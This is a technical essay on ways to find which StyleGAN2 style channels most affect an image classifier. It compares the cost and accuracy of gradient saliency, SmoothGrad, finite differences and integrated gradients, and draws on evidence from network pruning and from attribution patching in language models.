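If few channels matter, the user could test many at once and discard the whole group when the logit doesn't change. If it does change, the user splits the group in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any half that changes the logit. Halving 9,088 channels down to one takes about 14 rounds, so finding ten influential channels might take 140 to 280 runs. Doctors use the same method when they pool blood samples to look for a rare infection.

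Better guesses about which channels matter reduce the number of tests further. *Group Testing* (2019) describes a scheme that discards the least likely items without testing them, groups items with similar probabilities and then splits each group. Someone who has already screened the channels for one eyeglasses classifier could use that ranking as the starting guess for another.

Unlike blood samples, though, channels can cancel each other's effects. In the three-channel formula, raising $s_1$ by 5 adds 4.0 to $y$ and lowering $s_2$ by 3 subtracts 3.98, so moving both together leaves $y$ almost unchanged and the test discards the two channels that matter most. If a group contains all of a layer's styles and they change by the same factor, StyleGAN2's rescaling of weights cancels the change, and the test misses the group.

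A partial remedy is to test each group several times, choosing at random whether each channel moves up or down. Two equal effects then cancel in half of the tests, and the chance that they cancel in all five of five tests is about 3%. This multiplies the number of runs by up to five, and it can still miss a channel that has an effect in only one direction if the random choices never pick that direction.

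The reverse error wastes effort but is otherwise harmless. Many tiny effects can add up to a large one, and the user then looks for an influential channel that doesn't exist. Large groups are also impractical with visible steps, because moving hundreds of channels at once destroys the face. Groups of ten or twenty are more realistic, but they save much less work.

### Elementary effects

Engineers face a similar problem with slow computer simulations that have many inputs. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris (1991) proposed changing one input at a time from randomly chosen starting points. The change in output divided by the step in the input is called an "elementary effect". Each input stays at its new value while the next one is changed, so $K + 1$ runs give one elementary effect for each of $K$ inputs. Repeating this from $N$ starting points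 takes $N(K+1)$ runs, according to *Sampling Designs*, part of the documentation for the pyDOE3 software package.

Each input gets two scores, the mean of its elementary effects and their standard deviation. A large standard deviation shows that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the response is curved or because other inputs change the effect. The slopes of channel A in the earlier table cancel across the four faces, but its standard deviation is about 1, so a user who looks at both scores won't miss it.

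For StyleSpace, Morris's method doesn't take fewer runs than the finite difference. Ten starting points take 90,890 runs. The method does check whether a channel's effect is consistent, and FairStyle's average over 128 faces is a similar idea. Morris's method also leaves each input at its new value, which suits StyleSpace poorly because the picture would no longer show a normal face after a few thousand changes. Returning to an unedited face before changing the next channel is better and takes no extra runs.

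If the measurements are noisy, testing 9,088 irrelevant channels at the usual 5% level would flag about 450 of them. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those flagged.

### Methods that switch inputs off

Most recent query-based methods hide parts of the input instead of changing them slightly. RISE, a well-known example, covers random parts of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the classifier confident. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that RISE typically needs thousands of masks, each with its own run of the classifier. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a later method, HSIC Attribution, that needs fewer masks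 because it uses a statistical measure of dependence instead of an average.

In StyleSpace, switching a channel off could mean resetting it to its average over many faces, which keeps it within its normal range. But resetting a channel that is already at its average changes nothing, so the method would give that channel a score of zero even if moving it would flip the classifier's answer. The method is therefore better for explaining the classifier's answer for a particular face than for finding every channel that could affect the classifier.

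The newest methods look for combinations of inputs. *SPEX* (2025) designs its masks so that, when only a few combinations matter, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), used between two and eight times $n \log_2 n$ masks for $n$ inputs in its tests. With 9,088 channels, even the lower figure means about 239,000 images for one face, many more than testing each channel separately would take. With the 390 channels left after Detect's screening, it means about 6,700, compared with 75,855 for testing every pair once.

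## Running times and results on the same generator

The time needed for a given number of runs depends on the machine. To choose a screening method for Detect, Chen and colleagues compared gradient saliency, SmoothGrad with 10 noisy copies, and finite differences on the same StyleGAN2 face generator, which has 9,088 channels. They used the same 50 starting faces for each method, each face generated from a different random seed.

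After each screening, Detect moved the selected channels one at a time by its usual step of 10, in the direction set by the score's sign, and recorded how far the logit fell. The edits are the same size for all three methods, so any difference in the average fall comes from the channels each method selected and the directions it predicted.

| Method | Mean drop in the logit | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
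| Gradient saliency | 0.506 ± 1.230 | 5.486 ± 0.294 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.581 ± 1.287 | 5.838 ± 0.290 |
| Finite difference | 0.062 ± 0.385 | 139.530 ± 1.164 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues tested only faces because they think a channel's sensitivity depends mainly on the generator's internal structure and not on the task. That is reasonable for the running times but doubtful for the quality of the rankings, since their own later experiments show two eyeglasses classifiers relying on different features. A classifier whose output has more small fluctuations might also gain more from SmoothGrad.

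### The cost of one pass

The times in the table cover more than screening. Going from one backward pass to ten added only 0.35 seconds, so a single pass can't account for the 5.5 seconds that gradient saliency took. Most of that time must go to work that all three methods share, probably editing the selected channels.

Subtracting the common part gives an estimate of what each operation costs. Let $t_b$ be the time for one run of the two networks followed by a backward pass, and $t_f$ the time for one run alone. Then

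$$t_b \approx \frac{5.838 - 5.486}{10 - 1} \approx 0.039 \text{ s} \qquad\qquad t_f \approx \frac{139.530 - 5.447}{9{,}088} \approx 0.0148 \text{ s}$$

where 5.447 is the gradient's time minus its one pass. These are estimates from differences between averages, and they assume that the code ran the noisy copies and the queries one after another. The estimate of $t_b$ is the shakier of the two. With 50 faces, the difference of 0.352 seconds has a standard error of about 0.06, so $t_b$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.026 to 0.052 seconds.

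Still, the estimates are roughly consistent with the expected amount of computation. A backward pass needs roughly two multiplications for every one in the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back and one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights. So $t_b$ should be about three times $t_f$, and the estimated ratio is 2.6.

Nvidia's documentation for its PyTorch version of StyleGAN2, which the programmer ykilcher reproduces in *Apes*, provides an outside check. Computing a standard quality measure at 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 13 minutes on one V100 graphics card. This involves generating 50,000 pictures and running an image classifier on each, so each picture takes 15.6 milliseconds. That is close enough to 14.8 milliseconds to make the estimate believable, though the match is partly luck because Chen and colleagues don't name their hardware.

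The common part also takes about as long as expected. Its 5.4 seconds are enough for about 370 edits at 14.8 milliseconds per run, and Detect's later limit of 15 channels per layer allows at most 390 edits.

Screening alone takes about 0.04 seconds per face with the gradient, 0.4 seconds with SmoothGrad and 134 seconds with finite differences. Finite differences are therefore about 3,400 times as slow as the gradient for screening, although the times in the table differ by a factor of only 25.

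Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. With its best screening method, Detect took an average of 1.3 seconds to find misclassified pictures in the eyeglasses task, so the screening must take far less than 5.5 seconds. Mimicry, an earlier tool that searches the whole of *w* without screening channels, took 96.8 seconds on the same task. Detect's speed advantage varied a lot between tasks. On dog breeds, a simplified version of Detect took 3.7 seconds and Mimicry took 12.3.

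### Larger jobs

Suppose a user screens $I$ images with $C$ channels, moves each channel in $D$ directions (one or two), and then edits the $K$ best channels on every image. SmoothGrad uses $N$ copies, and the random-directions method uses $R$ random moves.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | $I\,t_b$ |
| SmoothGrad | $I\,N\,t_b$ |
| Finite difference | $I\,(DC + 1)\,t_f$ |
| Random directions | $I\,(R + 1)\,t_f$ |
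| Testing the selected channels once | $I\,K\,t_f$ |

The number of channels $C$ appears only in the formula for finite differences. It matters indirectly with random directions, because more channels need more random moves.

For 100 images and two directions, finite differences take about 1.8 million queries, or nearly seven and a half hours. The plain gradient takes about 4 seconds, and SmoothGrad with 10 copies takes about 40. Testing 390 channels on each image then takes nearly 10 minutes, whichever method selected them, so with gradients these edits take almost all the time. Using SmoothGrad with 50 copies would add about three minutes.

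With about 3,400 copies per face, SmoothGrad would take as long as one finite-difference pass in a single direction. The three-channel example needed 1,800 copies for a reliable order, which would take about 70 seconds, half as long as the finite-difference pass.

The same time per image gives rough running times for the other query-based methods. FairStyle's 2.3 million images would take about nine and a half hours, and the 239,000 masks that ProxySPEX would need for all 9,088 channels would take about an hour. The 3,400 random moves estimated earlier would take 50 seconds, although curvature in the logit would probably increase that.

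If the classifier runs behind a web service, $t_f$ also includes the wait for a reply. With a wait of 0.2 seconds and pictures sent one at a time, one face takes over half an hour, and 100 faces in two directions take more than four days. The service's price per picture or its limit on requests may then matter more than the user's hardware.

### Batching, memory and fewer layers

With finite differences, a graphics card can process several edited pictures at once, because each edit starts from the same face and doesn't depend on the results of the others. If a batch of eight takes four times as long as one picture, the total time halves. But a single 1024 by 1024 picture already uses much of a card's capacity, so the gain may be small. Even a tenfold speedup would leave the 100-image job at 45 minutes, compared with 4 seconds for the gradient. Splitting the work across several cards gives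 a more predictable speedup, since they don't need to exchange data until the end.

SmoothGrad's copies can also share a batch. The user adds up their logits and runs one backward pass from the sum, and each copy still gets its own gradient because no copy influences another's logit. This requires the classifier to be in evaluation mode, because in training mode some networks normalize each picture using the rest of the batch, which lets the copies influence each other's logits.

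Memory limits the batch size. A forward pass alone can discard each feature map once the next layer has used it, but a backward pass requires them all. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, the outputs of StyleGAN2's 17 feature-map layers hold about 131 million numbers, or half a gigabyte in 32-bit precision. Actual use is higher, because the software usually stores several intermediate versions and the classifier has feature maps too. A batch of ten copies takes ten times as much memory. Running the copies one at a time takes no more than a single gradient, apart from a running total for each channel.

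If even one backward pass doesn't fit in memory, the software can discard most of the maps and recompute them during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward run, which raises the time per gradient from about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds.

Mixing 16-bit (half-precision) and 32-bit numbers makes StyleGAN2 generate pictures about 1.3 times as fast and cuts memory use by a factor of 1.5, according to Nvidia's estimates listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. That speedup would reduce the time for finite differences from 134 seconds to about 103, but rounding harms finite differences more than the other methods. A gradient takes only 0.04 seconds, so the speedup would save little time there.

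The running time of finite differences is proportional to the number of channels tested, so restricting the search to some layers shortens it. Testing all 6,048 channels other than the colour channels takes 89 seconds, and testing only the 1,536 at the 8 by 8 resolution, where Wu and colleagues found all four eyeglasses channels, takes 23 seconds. With gradients, restricting the search to coarse layers saves almost no time, because the backward pass has to go through every finer layer to reach them.

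Skipping the fine layers in an audit saves too little time to justify the risk of missing spurious channels. The two highest resolutions have only 384 channels between them, so leaving them out saves less than six seconds per face. Chen and colleagues report that spurious channels for the eyeglasses classifiers appeared more often in the middle and late layers, especially from 512 by 512 upwards, while relevant ones were concentrated between 4 by 4 and 16 by 16. However, they also describe the spurious features in this task as confined to the coarse level, which is inconsistent with that finding.

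Storing the unedited face's feature maps is a safer way to save time. A change to a colour channel leaves every feature map as it was, so the generator has to redo only one conversion to colour. For the other channels, it can restart at the edited layer. This saves less, because most of those channels are in coarse layers and most of the computation comes after them. Stored maps cut the generator's multiplications by about 40%, mostly because of the colour channels, but the classifier still has to run on every picture.

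### SmoothGrad against the plain gradient

Chen and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad offers the best trade-off between quality and running time. On average, it lowered the logit 15% more and took 6% longer. But the difference between the two average drops is only 0.075, and both standard deviations exceed 1.2.

A large standard deviation doesn't by itself show that a gap is due to chance, because the uncertainty of an average also depends on how many results went into it. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their standard deviations are across the 50 faces or across all the edits, so the number of results is unclear.

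If they are across faces, each method has 50 results. Treating the two sets as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.230^2 + 1.287^2}{50}} \approx 0.25$$

and a 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.57. The experiment would then be compatible with either method being clearly better.

If they are across edits, there may be about 370 results on each face, or 18,500 per method. The same formula then gives a standard error of 0.013 and a gap of nearly six standard errors, but this overstates the gap's significance because edits to the same face tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is only 0.05, the variance of each average is $1 + 369 \times 0.05 \approx 19$ times as large, and the gap falls to about 1.3 standard errors.

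The spread looks more like variation across edits, because averages over hundreds of edits per face would probably vary less. If one edit in ten lowered the logit by 4.2 and the other nine lowered it by 0.1 each, the mean drop would be 0.51 and the standard deviation 1.23, almost exactly the gradient's figures.

Neither calculation uses the fact that the methods can be compared face by face, presumably on the same 50 seeds. Some faces are easy to push towards a different answer whichever method picks the channels, and subtracting one method's result from the other's on each face removes this variation. If $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' results across $n$ faces, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the gap becomes

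$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the reported standard deviations, on the assumption that they are across the 50 faces.

| Correlation $r$ | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 0.036 | 2.1 |

A correlation as high as 0.98 is possible, because the two methods may select largely the same channels. So SmoothGrad could have a real advantage that can't be detected from the published averages.

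A paired analysis needs each method's average drop on each face, with both methods using the same generator noise and selecting the same number of channels. The analyst subtracts one average from the other on each face, then randomly swaps the labels "gradient" and "SmoothGrad" within faces many thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. This works even if a few faces have very large drops. Chen and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test to compare Detect with Mimicry, but that test treats the two groups as independent and would ignore the pairing here. SmoothGrad's noise is also random, so it should run several times on each face.

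If the correlation is 0.9, an experiment would need about 450 faces to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.075. At the published speeds, running both methods on them would take less than an hour and a half.

The comparison should also give the plain gradient the same time budget as SmoothGrad. One extra noisy copy takes as long as 2.6 edits, so in the time SmoothGrad spends on its nine extra passes, the gradient method could test about 24 more channels per face. Testing them might reveal an influential channel that would otherwise be found only with SmoothGrad's ranking.

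Better settings might also widen the gap between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Chen and colleagues don't give the noise level $\sigma$. If it was very small, SmoothGrad would have returned nearly the plain gradient, and similar results would have been inevitable. They used only 10 noisy copies, while the heatmaps of Smilkov and colleagues stopped changing much only beyond 50.

In discussing the table, Chen and colleagues write that the two gradient methods perform similarly, and the evidence supports this better than their conclusion that SmoothGrad is best. SmoothGrad adds only about a third of a second per face, so a user can run both methods and test the channels near the top of either list.

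### The weak finite-difference result

The channels selected by finite differences lowered the logit by only 0.062 on average, about an eighth of the drop from the channels selected by the gradient. This gap is hard to explain as a limitation of the method, because with a small enough step, a finite difference nearly equals the partial derivative and should select nearly the same channels.

A large step should also have worked. If the screening step was +10 on a face with a positive logit, the final edit would repeat the screening step for every channel that had lowered the logit. Only the channels that had raised it would need to move in the untested direction.

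If the standard deviations are across edits, most of the channels selected by finite differences hardly affected the classifier in either direction, so the ranking itself was poor. The standard deviation for finite differences was only 0.385, and combining it with the mean gives a root-mean-square change in the logit of 0.39, compared with 1.33 for the gradient. If finite differences had found the right channels but predicted the wrong directions, the edits would still have moved the logit a lot, sometimes down and sometimes up, so the mean would be near zero but the spread would be as wide as the gradient's.

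In the paper and its appendix, Chen and colleagues don't state the finite-difference step, the numerical precision or whether they kept the generator's noise fixed. Any explanation is a hypothesis until someone confirms these settings in their replication package.

The step may have been too small for half precision. The edits selected with the gradient lowered the logit by 0.506 over a distance of 10, or about 0.05 per unit, so a step of 0.01 would change the logit by only about 0.0005 for a typical selected channel. For a channel whose full edit lowers the logit by 4, the change would be about 0.004. Rounding could hide both changes.

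Another possible explanation for why only finite differences did badly is that the generator drew new noise for every run, which would hide the effect of a small step. Nvidia's sample code sets the noise to constant, as ykilcher shows, but in the usual PyTorch code for StyleGAN2 the noise is random unless the user changes it. The gradient methods would be almost unaffected because they never subtract one run's logit from another's.

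A programming error could have the same effect. If the code changed a style and did not restore it before changing the next one, each score would include the effects of all the earlier changes. The selected channels would then probably cluster near the end of each layer, which is easy to check.

The step size doesn't affect the running time. But the drop of 0.062 is poor evidence about how well finite differences can rank channels, so it isn't a good reason for a user with a black-box classifier to give up on them.

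A short test on one face, with fixed noise and 32-bit numbers, would narrow down the cause. It would compute finite differences for 200 channels with steps of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, which takes 800 runs, or about 12 seconds. If the scores agree with the backpropagated slopes at one of the smaller steps, the code is sound, and switching the random noise and half precision back on one at a time will show whether either ruins the ranking. If they agree at no step, the most likely cause is a mistake in the code for either the finite differences or the gradient.

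## Where a channel's slope misjudges its effect

Even a gradient computed without error can rank channels badly, because it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change and an edit is a large one. The table illustrates this with the formula $y = 0.8\,s_1 + 4\tanh(s_2) + 0.3\sin(20\,s_3)$. For each channel, it compares the change that the slope at $s = (0, 3, 0)$ predicts with the change that occurs when the channel is lowered by 3.

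| Channel | Slope | Predicted change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| $s_2$ | 0.04 | −0.12 | −3.98 |
| $s_3$ | 6 | −18 | +0.09 |

The gradient ranks the channels $s_3$, $s_1$, $s_2$, but their measured effects give the reverse order, $s_2$, $s_1$, $s_3$. The gradient's prediction for $s_2$ is more than 30 times too small, and its prediction for $s_3$ is about 200 times too large and has the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues treat every channel below Detect's cut-off as "inactive or behaviorally negligible", but this would be wrong for $s_2$, which has the largest measured effect of the three.

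### Saturation

A response saturates when it levels off. Once the glasses on a face are clearly visible, making the frames slightly thicker or thinner barely changes the logit, but removing the glasses changes it a lot. Using the logit instead of the probability avoids only the saturation that comes from converting the logit to a probability, and layers inside the classifier can still saturate.

The slope can even be exactly zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) works through an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) in which the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although moving $x$ back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

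SmoothGrad has the same problem unless its noisy copies reach the sloping part. With a noise level of 0.5, only 2.3% of copies fall below $x = 1$, so the expected score is 0.023, whereas the average slope over the move from 2 to 0 is 0.5. Finite differences with small steps also miss the effect. A large edit of the single channel finds it, but only if the edit goes in the right direction.

When a channel's slope misjudges its effect, the change in $y$ grows much faster than the step. Lowering $s_2$ by 1 changes $y$ by −0.12, but lowering it by 2 changes $y$ by −0.93. The second change is more than 7 times the first, whereas a linear channel's effect would only have doubled.

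### Fine oscillation

The slope of channel $s_3$, by contrast, overstates the channel's effect. The slope of 6 holds only over a tiny distance, since the ripple reaches its peak of 0.3 when the channel has moved by 0.08.

Smilkov and colleagues found such fluctuations in pixel gradients. The fluctuations may be milder in channel slopes, because each slope sums contributions from many pixels and independent fluctuations partly cancel. But they could still explain why some of the digit channels that Le Coz and colleagues ranked highest had no effect when moved.

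Finite differences with very small steps also fail in this way, as do averages of squared slopes. Ordinary SmoothGrad largely avoids the problem if it uses enough noise and enough copies. An edit large enough to be visible shows that the channel has little effect, so a channel like $s_3$ wastes only one edit, or takes a place on the list if the list has a fixed length. The direction of that edit is also arbitrary, because the sign of the slope describes only the nearest side of the ripple.

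You can recognize a misleading slope by its change of sign over a distance too small to see. At $s_3 = -0.157$, the slope is −6 instead of 6. Computing gradients at a few nearby points is enough to detect this change.

### Redundancy

The other two failures need at least two channels. Suppose a classifier accepts either of two signs of eyeglasses: the frames, controlled by $r_1$, or reflections on the lenses, controlled by $r_2$. A value of 1 means that the sign is clearly visible and 0 means that it is absent. The logit is

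$$y = 5\,(r_1 + r_2 - r_1 r_2)$$

On a face with both signs, $y = 5$. Removing only the frames or only the reflections leaves $y$ at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0.

The slope of $r_1$ is $5(1 - r_2)$, which is zero here, and the slope of $r_2$ is also zero. The expected SmoothGrad score is zero at every noise level, because the slopes at copies with stronger reflections cancel those at copies with weaker ones. Editing one channel at a time also has no effect, whatever the size of the edit, so even the exhaustive search that screening replaces would not detect either channel. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents the cancellation, and with a noise level of 0.2, the root mean square slope of each channel is 1.

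The slope of $r_2$ jumps from 0 to 5 once an edit removes the frames. Testing every pair of StyleSpace channels directly would take 41 million runs per face, or about a week at the speed estimated from Chen and colleagues' timings. Computing a new gradient after each of the 9,088 single edits would take about six minutes, and each gradient gives the slopes of all the other channels on the edited face. This finds pairs like the frames and reflections, but it could still miss a pair if the other channel's own response has saturated.

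### Interaction

A channel may also matter only after another has moved. Let $g$ control whether a face has glasses and $d$ how dark the lenses are, with

$$y = 2g + 3gd$$

On a bare face with $g = 0$ and $d = 0$, the slope is 2 for $g$ and 0 for $d$. Moving $g$ alone to 1 raises $y$ by 2, and moving $d$ alone to 1 leaves $y$ unchanged because there are no lenses to darken. Moving both to 1 raises $y$ by 5.

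On this face the gradient, SmoothGrad and single edits all give $d$ a score of zero. Unlike redundancy, this problem often disappears on a different face. The slope of $d$ is 3 where the glasses are already present. The symptom is a score near zero on some faces and large on others, so it is worth screening faces both with and without the attribute. An auditor would want to find $d$, since darkening the lenses shouldn't raise the classifier's output for glasses.

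Both failures come from a product of two channels. In the redundant pair, one channel hides the other's effect when it is present, whereas $g$ hides the effect of $d$ when $g$ is absent.

### Integrating gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, a method that replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path. The path runs from a baseline $s'$ to the style vector $s$, and channel $c$ scores

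$$\text{IG}_c = (s_c - s'_c)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t(G(s' + \alpha(s - s')))}{\partial s_c}\,d\alpha$$

The path passes through the steep parts of a response even if it ends on a flat part. The scores also add up to the difference between the two logits. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives both this property and the formula.

In the three-channel example, a baseline with all three channels lowered by 3 gives scores of 2.4 for $s_1$, 3.98 for $s_2$ and −0.09 for $s_3$. These are the measured effects with their signs reversed, because the path runs upwards from the baseline. Integration has corrected the errors caused by both saturation and oscillation.

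It also detects the two-channel cases, but its scores there don't equal the effects of single edits. With a baseline that has neither frames nor reflections, the frame and reflection channels each score 2.5, although removing either one alone does nothing. Between a bare face and a face with dark glasses, $g$ scores 3.5 and $d$ scores 1.5. These scores are enough to select the channels for testing, which should include joint edits.

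Software estimates the integral from gradients at a limited number of points. With 10 evenly spaced points, the score of $s_3$ is −1.94 instead of −0.09, because the ripple completes nearly ten cycles along the path and the points fall at similar places in each cycle. With 20 points, the score is −0.14. Comparing the sum of the scores with the true difference in $y$ helps detect this error. With 10 points, the sum is 4.44, but the true difference is 6.29.

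Computing twenty gradients is still fast, at about 0.8 seconds per face. Choosing the baseline is harder. A channel with the same value at both ends of the path always scores zero, so several baselines will reveal more channels than one. Two generated faces make good endpoints because styles are a linear function of *w* plus a constant, so every point on the path corresponds to some *w*.

A user could instead integrate along a separate path for each channel, holding the others fixed. The result would equal the measured effect exactly, but would take about an hour per face with 10 points per channel. Making one edit per channel gives the same numbers in just over two minutes.

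### How well slopes predicted effects in pruning

Researchers have compared slopes with measured effects on a large scale in work on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing the units that contribute least. Testing thousands of units one by one is slow, so they use gradient scores instead.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in turn from a network that classifies 200 species of birds. They recorded the absolute change in the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Their gradient score was the absolute value of the slope times the map's activation, because removing a map sets its activation to zero. They compared the rankings from the two measures using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

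Within single layers, the correlation averaged 0.73, with 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth. Across all layers together it was only 0.14, because the scores had different scales in different layers. Dividing each layer's scores by their L2 norm raised it to 0.73. On four other combinations of network and dataset, the same step raised the correlation from 0.02–0.37 to 0.55–0.78. This is good evidence for setting a quota per layer, or for normalizing each layer's scores before ranking all channels together.

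A later method, from *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), came closer. It multiplies each feature map by a gate set to 1 and scores the map by the squared slope with respect to the gate. On three ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and the squared change in loss across all layers was 0.93, 0.97 and 0.999.

These correlations can overstate how well a method screens channels, because they weight every channel equally and most channels have little influence. If a method ranked 9,088 channels perfectly, except that it scattered 50 of the 100 most influential ones at random through the list, the rank correlation would still be about 0.99. A user who tested only the top few hundred channels would miss nearly all of those 50.

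One result from the 2019 study is directly relevant to StyleGAN2. In the ResNet-18 network, moving the gates from just after a batch normalization step to just before it cut the correlation for one group of layers from 0.955 to 0.275. This is probably because batch normalization rescales each feature map to a standard size. Multiplying a map by 0.9 before this step has almost no effect, because the rescaling undoes it, but multiplying it by 0 removes the map. The slope is then near zero even though removing the map can have a large effect, as with any saturated response.

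A style is also a multiplier followed by a rescaling step, though a milder one, since a single style can still shift the mix. But its influence levels off as it grows. If the edited input has weight $s$ and the other inputs have a combined weight of 1, measured as a root sum of squares, the edited input's weight after rescaling is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}}$$

When the style $s$ is 3, the weight is 0.95 and its slope is 0.03. Based on that slope, moving the style to 0 should lower the weight by 0.09, but the true drop is 0.95. A style that dominates its layer may therefore have a misleadingly small gradient.

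Pruning also provides evidence about redundancy. *OrthoReg* (2020) notes that pruning methods usually add up the scores of individual filters as if they were independent, although filters within a layer are highly correlated. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Molchanov and colleagues, scores computed once gave clearly worse results than scores recomputed after each round of removals. But they also tried removing every combination of filters from the first layer of a very small network, and for small numbers of filters, the best combination was not significantly better than repeatedly removing the filter that mattered least. Interactions may therefore matter less when only a few units change, at least among that layer's 16 filters.

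*Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) reports a much weaker result, a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.046 between the gradient scores of removed parameters and accuracy after retraining. This is weak evidence about screening, because retraining lets a network compensate for the removed parameters, whereas a classifier under test stays the same when its input is edited.

### How well slopes predicted effects in language models

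Language-model researchers use the same approximation to find which internal units produce an answer. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, such as one asking for Barcelona's country and one asking for Beijing's. They then rerun the first prompt with one unit's activation replaced by its value from the second run, and record the change in the answer. This requires a separate rerun for every unit. Attribution patching estimates the change as the slope times the difference between the two activations, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all units together.

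Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed clearly fewer than the alternatives, including methods that patch groups of units. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. But it missed some important units, for two main reasons.

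The first was saturated attention. Each attention head in a language model divides a total weight of 1 among earlier words. When one word already has nearly all the weight, the slope is close to zero, even though patching may shift weight to other words. Kramár and colleagues recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the units concerned took less computation than two more forward passes.

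The same idea could help with StyleGAN2's rescaling. After a step in one style, a user could compute the layer's new rescaled weights exactly and multiply their change by the gradient with respect to those weights. This would need no extra images, but it would correct only for saturation in that layer's rescaling. Later layers and the classifier could still make the estimate wrong.

The second reason was cancellation, which happens when a unit affects the answer both directly and through later layers, in opposite directions. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. A channel's effects could also cancel, for instance if it made the reflections on the lenses more visible but washed out the frames.

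Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. This remedy helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellations tended to depend on the particular prompts.

They studied rankings and did not measure how accurate the estimated effects were. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this accuracy in five families of language models in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The table gives the median relative error for one model, Pythia-410M. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

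| Unit | Gradient estimate | With curvature correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons after their activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons before their activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

In the two rows for neurons, intervening just before the activation function instead of just after it makes the error about eight times as large, because the estimate then approximates one more nonlinear step. Styles come before both a rescaling step and an activation function, so they resemble the neurons in the third row more than those in the second.

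Medians also hide larger errors among the units that matter most. The five heads with the highest gradient scores included between 31% and 88% of the five with the largest measured effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, a head that helps detect repeated names had the seventh-largest effect among 144 heads, but the gradient ranked it 27th because it underestimated the effect by more than a factor of four. Testing the top 30 heads instead of the top 20 would have found it, so testing a longer list helps guard against such errors.

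### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the curvature of the response to its slope. For a single channel with response $f$ and a move of $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

$$\delta f' + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 f''$$

Adding a curvature term greatly reduced the errors for most of the units it was tested on, but it does not fix the three-channel ranking, because curvature at one point can't describe a response that changes shape further along. For $s_2$, the estimate improves from −0.12 to −0.47, still far from the actual effect of −3.98. For $s_3$, the curvature at the starting point is zero, so the estimate remains −18.

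Zhang and Wang found a similar limit. On one task with Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error on the five most influential heads from 22% to 47%, because the move was too long for the correction to work well. Splitting the move into five shorter ones and correcting each reduced the error to 18%.

They also treat a large ratio of the correction's size to the original estimate as a warning sign. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all units. In the example, the ratio is about 3 for $s_2$, well above that threshold, but zero for $s_3$, so the check misses the worst estimate.

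Curvature is also less practical to compute for StyleSpace, because a single combined calculation mixes each channel's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. Separating them exactly takes one calculation per channel, which is slower than editing every channel. Using random combinations of channels gives a faster estimate, but strong interactions make it noisy.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact measurements to correct attribution patching's estimates. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. Within a prompt, many components' errors also shared a sign. So the method measures a small sample of units exactly, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and uses its remaining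 measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same time to measure only the units with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since shifting the estimates by the median error of the highest-scoring units made the results worse in eight of nine settings. A related correction, learned from earlier prompts, raised the error of average effects by 52% on one task.

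Lower error doesn't necessarily produce a better list. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in the Gemma test, and adding the same amount to every unmeasured score doesn't change the signed order of those scores. The recurring errors are more useful for screening. If they also recur across faces, a channel whose effect the gradient underestimates on one face is worth editing on others, whatever its score there.

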